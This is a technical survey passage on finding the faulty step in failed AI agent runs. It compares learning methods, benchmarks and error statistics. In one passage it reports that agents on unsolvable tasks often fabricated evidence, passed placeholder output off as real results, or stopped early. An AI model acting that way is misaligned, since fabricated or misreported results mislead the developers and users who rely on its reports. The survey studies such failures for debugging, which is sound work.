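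G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The function δ updates the memory after every step, and a network has to learn both R and δ from the returns alone.

Because the model has memory, it can give two identical steps different values. In a task called Key, a treasure zone is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key from another zone, and the agent's position doesn't show whether it has the key. A model with memory could likewise learn to distinguish the coding agent's deletions with a backup from those without one, so the developer wouldn't have to split the step type by hand.

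Good and bad steps can also cancel in a sum, unlike faults under the OR rule. In the Timer task, the agent loses a point for each step in the treasure zone during about the first half of the run and gains a point for each step there afterwards. A return of 0 could mean that the agent never entered the zone, or that it spent equal time there in both halves.

Early and colleagues tested four networks on five tasks, using returns calculated from known reward functions in place of human judgements. Three of the networks contain an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step. The table shows their mean squared errors on the Key task.

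| Network | Error on returns | Error on step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts only the return | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts every reward | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current step as a direct input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second network has the lowest error on returns, but its error on step rewards is ten times that of the last network and barely lower than that of a model with no memory. The second network doesn't predict rewards during training, so Early and colleagues calculate each step's reward afterwards as the predicted return after that step minus the predicted return after the step before.

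The last network was the best overall. They restricted its memory to two numbers to plot it, and on the Key task the plot separated the moments before and after the agent picked up the key. When they trained agents on the learned rewards and memory, this network gave the best results of the three networks with memory. On Timer and a spacecraft-landing task, its agents did better than agents trained on the true rewards and hidden information. It also tolerated many wrong labels. With one exception, they had to swap the labels of at least 30% of the trajectories before it did as badly as the network without memory did on correct labels.

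These results are encouraging for localization, but the tasks are small, and a return contains more information than a failure label. A flexible memory also makes the localization less certain. If the network can keep the whole run in memory and detect its last step, it can assign a reward of 0 to every earlier step and the entire return to the last one, much as the collapsed network of Jia and colleagues used only the last prefix.

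### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

More recent work on safety returns to binary labels but still uses the subtraction method. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, consider a monitor that halts a run at its first unsafe step. The resulting label shows when the run became unsafe, which a plain failure label does not, but it doesn't show which earlier actions led there.

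An LSTM predicts from each prefix whether the run will end in a halt, and the method assigns each step blame equal to the increase in that prediction. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and the monitor then halts the run. The steps get 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the method adds the missing 0.1 to the last step so that the total is 1.

Gelo and colleagues prove that spreading the cost in this way doesn't change which policy is best, however poor the predictions are. The proof uses only the total cost of each run, so it would still hold if the first step of every halted run got all the blame. The result is reassuring for training a policy, but it isn't evidence that the right steps get the blame. Early and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the same subtraction gave them poor step rewards from very good predictions of the return.

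The method cut safety violations to roughly a fifth in simulated highway driving and a robotic-arm task, without a statistically significant loss of reward. On the highway, the learned cost rises gradually as the car approaches other traffic. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures statistical associations and identifies risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm, although they earlier describe this gradual rise as recovering "meaningful temporal causality".

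*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) compares inferred costs with true ones. It assumes that a run is acceptable until a hidden total of undesirable behaviour passes a threshold, and that later steps can't make the run acceptable again. The probability that the run is still acceptable is a product with one factor between 0 and 1 for each step, as in Zhang, Shan and colleagues' formula for reasoning steps. A factor near 1 means that the step adds little evidence of a violation, while a low factor means that the probability drops sharply at that step.

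In their tests, Low and colleagues labelled trajectories by whether the simulator's total cost exceeded 25, but did not give the network the costs or the threshold. On all eight tasks in their main comparison, the resulting policies had an average cost below 25. Policies from a simpler network, which was given no more information, did so on three tasks, although that network used 6,000 or 12,000 labelled trajectories per task, compared with about 2,700 to 5,800 for Low and colleagues' network.

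Low and colleagues also found that the inferred cost tends to be lower than average on steps whose true cost is zero, which is real but limited evidence of localization. The inferred cost typically peaks near the step at which the running total passes 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, the 26th takes the total over the limit but is no worse than the 25 before it, so the peak shows roughly when the run became unacceptable, not which steps made it so. Low and colleagues describe the inferred costs as substitutes that are useful for control, not as a recovery of the true ones. Their labels can also apply to prefixes of a run. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and not at step 40, the violation occurred somewhere in steps 21 to 40, which a single label for the whole run would not reveal.

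## Can the fault be found from failures alone, or from successes alone?

Most of the methods so far compare failed runs with successful ones, but a developer may have only one kind. An agent given tasks beyond its abilities produces only failures, while a reliable agent may produce hundreds of successes and one failure that the developer needs to explain.

Under the standard assumption, failures alone cannot show that any step is sound, because the hypothesis that every step is faulty fits all of them, as it did in Sabato and Tishby's counterexample. If the developer knows that exactly one step type is faulty, that type must occur in every failure. The coding agent's first two failures have only delete and overwrite in common, so one of those must be the faulty type. But a harmless type can also occur in every failure because it occurs in every run, and without successes the developer can't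 distinguish it from the faulty one.

From successes alone, a learner can tell that the steps they contain are not faulty. After the coding agent's first two successes, the faulty types could be delete, overwrite, both or neither. Under the coverage condition, enough successes would settle this, because only faulty types would be missing from all of them. But free-text steps hardly ever recur, so in practice a learner has to look for steps that are unlike anything in a success, rather than steps that never occur in one. A learner that has only failures also needs an assumption about how faulty steps look or how common they are.

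### A benchmark of failed runs

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, which has become a common benchmark for such methods. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work on a question together. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their 126 runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and average 52 steps.

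For each run, three experts labelled the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They judged this from the logs, which took 84 hours in total. The labels are not entirely reliable, because each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to find the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The table shows the percentage of logs in which each method identified the exact step when GPT-4o was not given the correct answer to the question.

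| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 16.6 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, all three methods did worse than random guessing. Reading one step at a time did best overall, averaging 14.2% across both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer.

### Looking for odd steps among failures

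Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues propose a method called SOAP, which builds its reference from failed runs. They treat the steps of these runs as draws from a mixture,

P = (1 − φ)P_ord + φP_err,

where P_ord is the distribution of ordinary steps, P_err is the distribution of failure-related steps, and φ is the unknown share of failure-related steps. These include later steps that the error has affected, as well as the error itself.

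The mixture alone doesn't determine which steps are ordinary and which are failure-related. If half the steps are file reads and half are searches, either kind could be the failure-related one. SOAP therefore also assumes that ordinary steps are the majority and share recurring patterns, so the steps that fit those patterns poorly are candidates for the fault.

To measure this, a language model reads the task and the run up to each step. The average of its internal activations over the step's text gives a vector v. SOAP stacks the vectors of all the reference steps as the rows of a matrix R and applies a singular value decomposition, R = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length they account for. The first few may reflect little more than a common format, so SOAP selects a band C of consecutive directions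 from the first 20. The score of a step is

S(v) = 1 / (q(v) + ε),

where q(v) is the average squared projection of v onto the directions in C, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A step scores highly if the patterns in the band are weak in it.

Steps that result from an error often score higher than the error itself. SOAP corrects for this using the language model's attention, which indicates how much each later step draws on each earlier one. For step i, Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by their attention to step i. The final score is S(vᵢ) + γBᵢ, where S(vᵢ) is the step's own score and γ is between 0 and 1. SOAP identifies the step with the highest final score as the error.

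In one short run, an agent submits code that loops over a missing search result, and the next step is the resulting error message. The code initially scores 17.44 thousandths and the message 21.64, so ranking by these scores alone would pick the message as the fault. Because the message draws mainly on the code, SOAP multiplies the message's score by γ, which is 0.6, and adds it to the code's score, giving 17.44 + 0.6 × 21.64 = 30.42. No later step adds to the message's score, so it stays at 21.64 and SOAP correctly picks the code.

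### When the fault is the most common pattern

Suppose an agent makes the same mistake once in every five-step run, while its other four steps vary with the task. Each step is a vector of length 1. The mistake always points in one direction, and the ordinary steps are spread evenly over ten others, with all eleven directions at right angles to each other. In 100 runs, 100 steps point in the mistake's direction and 40 in each of the others. The mistake makes up a fifth of all steps, but its direction is the most common.

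If the band contains only the first direction, the mistake gets the lowest score and every ordinary step gets the highest, but if it contains the other ten directions, the mistake gets the highest score. The failed runs alone cannot determine which band to use, because their vectors would be identical if the repeated step were a harmless opening routine and the fault were somewhere else.

Diverse density makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the failed runs have something in common. Which assumption works better depends on whether a developer faces one recurring fault or many different ones. SOAP probably has an advantage on Who&When, because the runs in that dataset come from many systems working on different questions. A developer debugging a single agent may well see the same fault again and again.

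### Where SOAP still uses step labels

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use 30% of the runs as the reference, with the step labels hidden, 20% for validation and 50% for testing. They use the errors marked in the validation runs to choose the band, as well as γ, two settings for the attention weights, and the layer of the language model that supplies the vectors. Each layer has 210 possible bands, but there are only about 25 short validation runs and 12 long ones. The phrase "Without Step-Level Labels" in the paper's title is therefore true of the reference directions but not of the whole procedure.

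The table gives the percentage of test runs in which each method found the exact step without being given the correct answer. Except in the GPT-5 row, every method that needs a language model uses Qwen3.5-9B. ErrorProbe prompts a language model to propose a suspect and verify it. Random guessing scores lower here than in the original paper on the short runs and slightly higher on the long ones, which is one sign that the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

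| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| Always the longest step | 19.0 | 19.5 |
| ErrorProbe | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| ErrorProbe with GPT-5 | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| Classifier trained on the validation labels | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| SOAP with random directions | 33.3 | 25.3 |
| SOAP without the attention correction | 39.2 | 33.3 |
| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 |

SOAP does well for a method that uses a fairly small language model and doesn't ask it any questions. Its lead is clearest on the long runs, but each test set has only 29 of them, so each run counts for 3.4 points. On the short runs, ErrorProbe with GPT-5 is slightly ahead of SOAP, and a newer model might widen the gap.

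With random directions, which contain no information about the failed runs, SOAP still finds a third of the errors in short runs, because it keeps the language model's vectors, the attention correction and the settings chosen with labels. Using directions from the failed runs instead adds 14 points on short runs and 9 on long ones. With a second language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it adds 9 points on short runs and 1 on long ones.

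### Learning what success looks like

Yeh and colleagues take the opposite approach with OAT. They collected 103 successful runs of a tool-using agent from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, averaging seven steps each, and trained on about 80% of them. Each step is again represented by a vector of a language model's activations, which OAT compresses to 64 numbers.

OAT treats a run as a path through the space of these vectors. Let u go from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at its end, and let X(u) be a smooth curve through the observed steps. A small neural network f updates a hidden state z according to

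dz = f(u, z) dX(u),

so the state responds to how the run moves as well as to where it began. From this state, OAT reconstructs the vector hₜ of each step as ĥₜ, and training minimizes the reconstruction errors on successful runs. In a failed run, the score of step t is its reconstruction error,

eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖².

A large error suggests that the run has moved in a way that successful runs don't. OAT extends the earlier strategy of suspecting every step type missing from the successes by measuring a distance instead of checking for an exact match.

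OAT flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step above a threshold. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold so that 20% of the steps in held-out successful runs exceed it, so a typical successful run of seven steps gets one or two flags. The threshold limits false flags only on steps that resemble those in successful runs. It does not limit them on a harmless search for missing files that occurs only after a bad deletion, because such a search violates the coverage condition.

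The researchers tested OAT on 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs in which they had marked every step that contributed to the failure. With the threshold, OAT finds 48% of the marked steps, and 44% of the steps it flags are marked. Its F1 score is 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5 and 0.255 for picking one random step per run. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector used here to score each step separately, reaches 0.411. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing steps with successful ones, with modelling the path adding only a little.

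They also applied the trained network to Who&When, after rescaling its vectors to match the variances and correlations of those from MCP-Atlas. The rescaling uses the unlabelled failed runs, so this test does not rely on successes alone. The three highest-scoring steps include the decisive error in 45% of runs.

Yeh and colleagues also report that the first step above the threshold comes before the marked error in 68% of the Who&When runs and after it in 32%. They interpret this as a sign that OAT tends to detect where the trouble starts, but false alarms alone could explain much of it. On average, about three steps precede the marked error in short runs and 15 in long ones. If each of those steps had an independent 20% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one would do so in up to about 64% of the runs.

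### Unusual steps and faulty steps

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step may not cause a failure, and that the step that does cause it may look normal. One of their runs contains both problems. From step 5 to step 15, an agent looks for a particular pull request (a proposed code change) by paging through the full list. This is slow but not wrong, yet OAT gives these steps steadily higher scores. At step 16, the agent wrongly concludes that the pull request can't be found. OAT doesn't flag this step, probably because an agent can also report an unsuccessful search in a run that later succeeds.

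The distance between two vectors reflects how differently a language model represents two steps, which may have little to do with whether the difference matters. Restoring a file from a snapshot is rare but harmless, whereas deleting the wrong file may differ from deleting the right one by one character in the file's name.

Long runs make the problem worse. If 20% of clean steps score above the threshold, a 50-step run with one fault produces about ten false alarms. A developer could instead check only the highest-scoring step, but the fault then has to outscore every other step. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with marked root causes, a median of 48 steps follow the cause. If each of those steps had an independent 5% chance of scoring higher than the cause, the cause would outscore them all with probability 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9%. The best of five existing methods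 tested on the benchmark finds the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and a new method introduced with the benchmark finds it in 24.1%.

*Error Trace Regression*, a proposal on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, also uses healthy runs as a reference. It measures how unusual each step is, then combines this with the step's position to estimate the probability that the run will fail. The abstract reports that the method finds 81% of root causes (a sensitivity of 0.81), compared with 47% for a baseline that uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each step. But flagging every step would find all the causes, and the abstract does not report a false-alarm rate. It also claims a proof that the estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the right value as the data grow. Even an accurate probability of failure may not identify the cause, as the difference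 between bag error and step error shows. The abstract has no named authors or accompanying paper, so its figures and proof remain unchecked and are weak evidence.

### Are failures a better reference than successes?

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran OAT on the same Who&When test runs as SOAP, with the same language model. OAT's highest-scoring step was the decisive error in 16.7% of short runs and 10.1% of long ones, compared with 47.6% and 34.5% for SOAP. Always choosing the longest step also did better than OAT. Their version of OAT seems faithful to the original, because its top three steps include the error in about 47% of runs across the two groups, close to the 45% that Yeh and colleagues report.

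Even so, this comparison of failures with successes is confounded by other differences. SOAP had reference runs and labelled validation runs from the same benchmark, while OAT learned from a different benchmark and used its published settings.

A better test changes only the reference. SOAP finds the error in 42.9% of short Who&When runs and 28.7% of long ones when the reference is 50 failed MCP-Atlas runs, and in 38.1% and 28.7% when it is 50 successful ones. With the second language model, accuracy is higher with the failed runs, by 4.2 points on short runs and 2.3 points on long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues conclude that failed runs are more informative, but the evidence is weak because accuracy on these small test sets typically varies by 2 to 5 points from one random split to another.

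SOAP's formula doesn't use the outcomes of the reference runs either, so it would produce the same directions from the same steps if every run had succeeded. With a reference that mixed newly generated successes and failures, SOAP reached 46.6% on the short runs, close to the original 47.6%. SOAP probably needs a sample of typical steps more than it needs failures.

Figures from separate papers are harder to compare because the same method can score differently in each. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% on the short runs for its method, which follows the dependencies between steps. That is almost equal to SOAP's score, but *FALAT* also reports 37.3% for an earlier method called CHIEF, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured at most 31% for CHIEF across four language models.

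### What both kinds of run could add

A method with both kinds of run could ask whether a step is more common in failures than in successes, instead of whether it is unusual. Suppose that clean steps have the same distribution in both. If a kind of step makes up a share f of the steps in failed runs and a share s of those in successful runs, then the fraction of those steps in failed runs that are faulty is

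1 − (1 − φ)s/f.

The table gives an invented example in which φ, the share of faulty steps in failed runs, is 10%.

| Kind of step | Share in failures | Share in successes | Faulty fraction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| Restore from a snapshot | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Delete a file | 5% | 1% | 82% |

The comparison clears the restore step, even though the step is rare enough for an anomaly detector to flag. The comparison also works when a step type is too coarse. Deletions with a backup occur in successful runs, so elimination would clear all deletions, even though most deletions in failed runs are faulty. A developer wouldn't know φ in advance but could estimate it from the reads. No kind of step can have a ratio f/s below 1 − φ, and the ratio for reads is 0.9, so φ is at least 10%. It is exactly 10% if reads are never faulty.

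Successful runs would also distinguish the repeated mistake from a harmless opening routine, because only the routine would occur in successes too.

Peng and Zhang's correction for clean steps uses much the same idea. Neither Yeh and colleagues nor Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues test a method that contrasts failed and successful runs this way, so its accuracy on agents is unknown. The method also assumes that clean steps have the same distribution in both kinds of run. This is false for symptoms, such as searching for missing files after a bad deletion, which are more common in failures and so look faulty. To show that these steps are not the fault, a developer would need other evidence, such as rerunning the agent with the deletion changed.

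## What if a failed trajectory has no single faulty step?

A failed run can contain several faulty steps without contradicting the standard assumption. The assumption is false if a successful run contains a faulty step, if a failed run contains none, or if a step's label depends on the steps around it. All three happen in agents' logs, and each misleads a learner in a different way.

### Errors in successful runs

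Suppose the coding agent deletes a file without a backup, notices that the tests no longer run, recovers the file from the version history and finishes the task. The deletion was a mistake, but it occurs in a successful run, so elimination treats it as correct. The same happens when an error is never repaired but still leads to the right answer. For example, someone who adds 2 and 2 instead of multiplying them still gets 4.

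Repairs are common. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs from Who&When and AgentDebugBench, a similar benchmark. The annotators found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. In each run, the benchmark's labels mark one critical error as responsible for the failure. The table shows what happened to the other 331.

| What happened later | Errors | Share |
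|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired the error | 205 | 61.9% |
| The error persisted to the final outcome | 104 | 31.4% |
| Nobody repaired the error, but it did no harm | 22 | 6.6% |

In one harmless case, an agent counted four search results as two, and no later decision depended on the number.

All 50 runs failed, so these counts don't show how many errors a typical successful run contains. But an agent that repairs so many errors in failed runs probably repairs many in successful ones too.

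Successful runs also contain ineffective steps. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) annotated thousands of runs by coding agents built on five language models. In the successful runs, they marked steps that did not contribute to the solution or that the agent later reverted. They counted 22% of the steps in successful runs as ineffective, compared with 40% in failed runs. Not all of these steps are errors, since reading the same file twice is wasteful but harmless. Li and colleagues also left out successes of fewer than ten steps, which probably contain less wasted effort.

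For mathematics, Jia and colleagues give no estimate of how often flawed reasoning leads to a right answer.

### Comparing success rates

When an agent can repair a fault and still succeed, elimination can rule out the faulty step type. In the earlier example with 200 step types, one type is faulty, each type occurs in a tenth of runs, and 88 runs are enough for elimination to find the fault. Now suppose the agent repairs the fault in 62% of the runs that contain it, a figure taken from Qi and colleagues for illustration. The chance that the faulty type appears in none of the successes among 88 runs is (1 − 0.1 × 0.62)⁸⁸, or about 0.4%, so elimination almost always rules it out.

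As with a weak test suite, the remedy is to compare success rates. Runs with the faulty type succeed 62% of the time, while runs with a given clean type succeed 96% of the time because only a tenth of them also contain the fault. If the developer flags every type whose runs succeed less than 80% of the time, about 530 runs are enough to classify all 200 types correctly with 95% confidence. This figure comes from the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on chance variation. Repairs therefore mean the search needs about six times as many runs.

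The gap between the two rates shrinks as the agent gets better at repairs, although the fault also does less harm. Success rates still can't always distinguish a fault from its symptoms. If the agent runs a search after every bad deletion and at no other time, trajectories with the search succeed exactly as often as trajectories with the deletion.

### A test with flawed solutions labelled correct

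Jia and colleagues tested how well their softmax pooling tolerates flawed successes. They started with the 30,000 solutions labelled through human annotation, half of which were correct. They replaced some of the correct solutions with ones that contain an error, kept the label "correct", and trained a new model at each noise level. The table gives the F1 scores for finding the first error on ProcessBench.

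| Correct solutions replaced | School problems | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.1 | 64.3 |
| 5% | 72.8 | 62.4 |
| 10% | 76.4 | 62.4 |
| 15% | 74.6 | 62.8 |
| 20% | 73.8 | 62.0 |

Replacing 20% of the correct solutions lowers the average by 2.4 points, which supports Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the method is robust to this kind of noise. Most of the drop comes with the first 5%, and on the school problems 5% noise lowers the score more than 20% does, so part of the pattern is probably chance variation between training runs.

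The noise is also fairly mild. At the highest level, 3,000 flawed solutions are labelled "correct" and 15,000 are labelled "incorrect", so five out of six flawed solutions have the right label. The experiment doesn't cover the case where an agent repairs most errors of some kind, so that most runs containing such an error succeed.

### Failures that no step caused

Suppose the package server is down during the run {read, edit, test}, so the run fails although every step was sound. Elimination still works well despite such failures, as the 200-type example showed, because it uses only successful runs to clear steps.

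Methods that try to explain every failure are more fragile. When exactly one type is faulty, ruling out every type missing from a failed run more than halved the number of runs needed, to 42. But if a run without the faulty type fails by bad luck, this method rules out the real fault. If 5% of would-be successes fail this way, the chance of it happening at least once in 42 runs is 86%. Diverse density has a similar weakness, since a failed run with no step near the true fault multiplies that fault's score by a number close to zero.

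Bad luck can also make a harmless step look faulty. If the unlucky run includes a rare, harmless type of step that has not yet appeared in a successful run, that type becomes the only possible explanation for the failure.

Impossible tasks are a worse problem than bad luck, because collecting more runs doesn't help. Every run of an impossible task fails, so any type of step that only that task requires will occur only in failures.

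Li and colleagues' data suggest that neither problem is rare. They discarded 825 of 6,109 complete runs (13.5%) because the software environment was misconfigured or the task files were corrupted. None of the five language models solved any task in 65 of the 340 task categories. Many of these 65 involve formal verification, computer vision or outdated software. A better agent might solve these tasks, but they would have the same labels if they were impossible.

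On the unsolved tasks, the agents often fabricated evidence, presented placeholder output as real results, or stopped early. A learner that finds such steps mainly in failures will treat them as the cause of failure. Fabricating a result is a fault worth fixing, but an honest agent might have failed the same tasks too.

A developer can avoid much of this by leaving out tasks that no agent has solved, because one success by any agent shows that a task is possible.

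### Steps that are harmful only together

Connecting to a company's live database is harmless if the agent only reads from it, and running a clean-up script is harmless on a test database. But running the script while connected to the live database destroys customers' records.

Suppose the runs {connect, read} and {clean up, test} succeed and the run {connect, clean up} fails. None of the four step types can be faulty, because they all occur in successful runs, so no set of faulty types explains the failure. If the failed run had also contained a type that occurs in no successful run, the model would have attributed the failure to that type.

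The standard assumption holds again if the instances are pairs of types, since a run then fails if and only if it contains the harmful pair. But 200 types form 19,900 pairs, and if each type occurs independently in a tenth of runs, each pair occurs in only 1% of them. With one harmful pair, elimination needs about 1,300 runs instead of 88. With one harmful group of three, there are 1,313,400 candidates and elimination needs about 17,100 runs. Most of the increase comes from the rarity of the combinations, since the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

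If the order of the two steps matters, the number of candidate pairs doubles to 39,800. An agent's habits can also keep some harmless pairs out of every successful run, however many runs the developer collects.

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues count failures caused by a combination of steps. Their annotators trace a failure back to one earliest step, so they would record a harmful combination as a single error.

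### Steps that are faulty only in some contexts

An airline's customer-service agent uses the same command for every refund, but a refund is right only when the airline's policy allows it. As with deletions that have a backup, one legitimate refund in a successful run is enough to rule out all refunds as faulty steps by elimination, including those that violate the policy.

Failed agent trajectories normally seem to have no single faulty step. Qi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 486 failed runs, 400 from customer-service tasks and 86 from software engineering. Annotators recorded what each critical error conflicted with.

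| Critical error conflicts with | Customer service | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| The task's instructions | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| Earlier events in the run | 46.3% | 24.1% |

In both sets, at least 97% of the critical errors were wrong because of something outside the step. This figure may overstate the problem, because the classification requires every agent error to conflict with something. For example, if every task requires the agent to test its code, submitting untested code conflicts with the instructions, but it is also always wrong and would make a good step type.

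Adding context to the definition of a step type solves the problem but requires more runs. Suppose each of the 200 types is split into ten, according to what the user asked for, and only one of the resulting 2,000 is faulty. If each occurs in 1% of runs, elimination takes about 1,065 runs instead of 88.

### Other rules for combining steps

A developer can keep the instances as they are and change the rule that turns step labels into a run label. For example, if an agent can recover from one error but not from two, a run fails when it contains at least two faulty steps. Gan and colleagues' formula with break and repair probabilities is another alternative to the OR rule, and it also accounts for the order of the steps.

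Sabato and Tishby's bound on the VC dimension covers any known rule that turns clean and faulty labels for steps into a label for the run. Their upper limit on the number of runs needed to learn to predict failures under the OR rule therefore also holds under the two-error rule. But the two-error rule makes faults harder to locate, because a success shows only that at most one of its steps is faulty. Any one type could be the only faulty one without contradicting any success, so successes alone can never show that a type is clean.

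The missing evidence has to come from failed runs. If a run that contains only delete and overwrite fails, both must be faulty. If a run with delete and search then succeeds, search is not faulty, because a second fault alongside delete would have made the run fail. But if a kind of error never occurs in the same run as another error, it never causes a failure, and the labels can't distinguish it from a clean step.

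The developer also has to choose the right rule. The OR rule, for example, failed in Raff and Holt's test with two required kinds of point.

### Scoring only the current argument

Jia and colleagues propose applying their method to self-correcting reasoning by representing an argument as a graph. The nodes are premises and conclusions, and arrows lead to each conclusion from its grounds. A new step usually adds nodes, but a correction can also delete or change them. The graph contains an error if any of its conclusions is false or doesn't follow from its grounds.

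Suppose a solution starts with 6 × 7 = 48 and adds 2 to get 50, then corrects 48 to 42 and gets 44. The graph contains an error after the first two steps. The correction removes both 48 and 50, so the graph has no errors from then on.

To score such a solution, a developer would write out the current graph after each step as an ordinary argument, leaving out the retracted parts, and give this text to the trained model. A rise in the error score would suggest that the last step introduced a mistake, and a fall would suggest that it repaired one. The developer would still train the model on solutions without backtracking, where the standard assumption is more plausible.

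Jia and colleagues present this as a concept and report no experiment. A person or another language model would have to decide which statements a correction retracts, and mistakes there would carry over into the scores. A harmless error, such as the miscounted search results, would also stay in the graph even though the final answer doesn't depend on it. For agents, withdrawing a statement doesn't undo an action. A deleted file stays deleted until the agent restores it, so the graph would have to describe the environment as well as the argument.

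### The first step after which success is impossible

In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) study agents that carry out tasks on websites, with a limit of T actions per run. Let νₜ be 1 if some sequence of at most T − t further actions leads to success from the state after action t, and 0 otherwise. They define the fault as the first action t for which νₜ is 0.

Every failed run provably has exactly one faulty action under four assumptions. The number of actions is limited, the same action in the same state always has the same result, the run gets a single label of success or failure at the end, and the task is solvable from the start.

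Suppose success is still possible after action t + 1. Then some sequence of at most T − t − 1 actions leads to it. Putting action t + 1 in front of that sequence gives at most T − t actions that lead to success from the state after action t, so success was possible then too. So once success is impossible, it stays impossible. Since ν is 1 at the start of a solvable task and 0 at the end of a failed run, it changes from 1 to 0 exactly once. The agent could have avoided this change, because success was possible just before that action and so some other action would have kept it possible.

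This definition deals with several of the problems above. A repaired error is not the fault, because success was still possible after it. If two steps are harmful only together, the later one is the fault, provided nobody can undo the damage. The definition also accounts for context, because ν depends on the whole state of the environment.

The standard assumption holds exactly again if the instances are prefixes and a prefix is positive when ν is 0. Every failed run then contains a positive prefix, and all prefixes of a successful run are negative, even if the agent made mistakes along the way.

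However, the fault may not be the step a developer wants to find. Suppose a coding agent can take eight actions and needs four of them to read a file, edit it, test the result and submit it.

| Action | Actions still needed | Actions left | Success possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 1. Read the file | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 2. Search | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3. Delete the wrong file | 4 | 5 | Yes |
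| 4. Search | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 5. Search | 4 | 3 | No |

The first unrecoverable step is the search at action 5, although the obvious mistake is the deletion, which would have taken an extra action to undo. With a limit of nine actions, action 5 would not have been the fault. With no limit, there might be no unrecoverable step, because the agent could search forever without making success impossible. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that their definition may not identify the root cause, such as a page that the agent misread three steps earlier.

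Qi and colleagues' system, which uses a language model to read the log, treats such delays differently. It keeps an error as a possible cause of the failure if the agent repaired it only after using up more than half of the run. When the researchers removed the stage that classifies errors by whether they were repaired and whether they had lasting effects, the share of critical errors that the system found exactly fell from 52.8% to 46.3% in customer service and from 24.4% to 16.3% in software engineering.

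Taken literally, their definition of a critical error, which comes from Who&When, selects the first error of any kind in a solvable run, even if the agent soon repaired it. That error meets the definition because correcting it would have led to success if every later step had also been correct. Annotators therefore have to judge which error was responsible for the failure. Defining the critical error as the first unrecoverable step avoids that judgement.

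However, "some sequence of actions" includes sequences that no real agent would find. If the task is to look up a fact, the agent succeeds by submitting the right answer, which even a completely lost agent could do by a lucky guess. Under a literal reading of the definition, ν therefore stays at 1 until the agent submits a wrong answer or runs out of actions.

This may be one reason why a language model rarely finds the step. Ishmam and Marino asked their teacher model to locate the fault in 200 failed runs. Two people independently marked the first step after which too few actions remained to succeed. The model chose that step in 7% of the runs and an earlier one in the rest. The people also marked the step at which the agent entered a loop it never left. Compared with that step, the model's choice was the same in about a quarter of the runs, earlier in two thirds and later in about a tenth.

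Ishmam and Marino consider early answers harmless because they use the answer only to decide where the teacher should start rewriting the run. Early answers are wrong for a developer who wants the unrecoverable step. But the model was instructed to find the earliest step that set the run on the path to failure, and its instructions left out the limit on actions, so it may often have picked a step closer to the root cause.

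The definition also depends on the proof's assumptions. On live websites, the same action can have different results. Ishmam and Marino suggest replacing ν with the highest achievable probability of success. That probability can rise again, for example when refreshing a page restores a lost option, so the definition would need a cut-off. If a task is impossible from the start, the formula picks the first action, even though no other action would have helped.

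Trajectory labels give only one-sided evidence about ν. If any agent succeeds from a given state within the limit, success was possible there. But a thousand failures from that state may mean only that the agent isn't good enough. A weak agent therefore violates the coverage condition, and a learner that relies on this condition may label a step as faulty even though a better agent could still have succeeded after it.

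## Which extra evidence settles what more trajectories cannot?

If the coding agent always deletes and overwrites in the same run, a developer can never tell from its logs which action causes the failure. A developer who can control what happens in a run, or pay an expert to label a few steps, may be able to find out quickly.

### Adding one step to a successful run

The coding agent's first run, {read, edit, test}, succeeded. Suppose the developer creates a minimal pair, two runs that differ in a single step, by repeating the run with a deletion added, and {read, edit, delete, test} fails. Under the standard assumption, read, edit and test are clean because the first run succeeded, so the deletion must be faulty.

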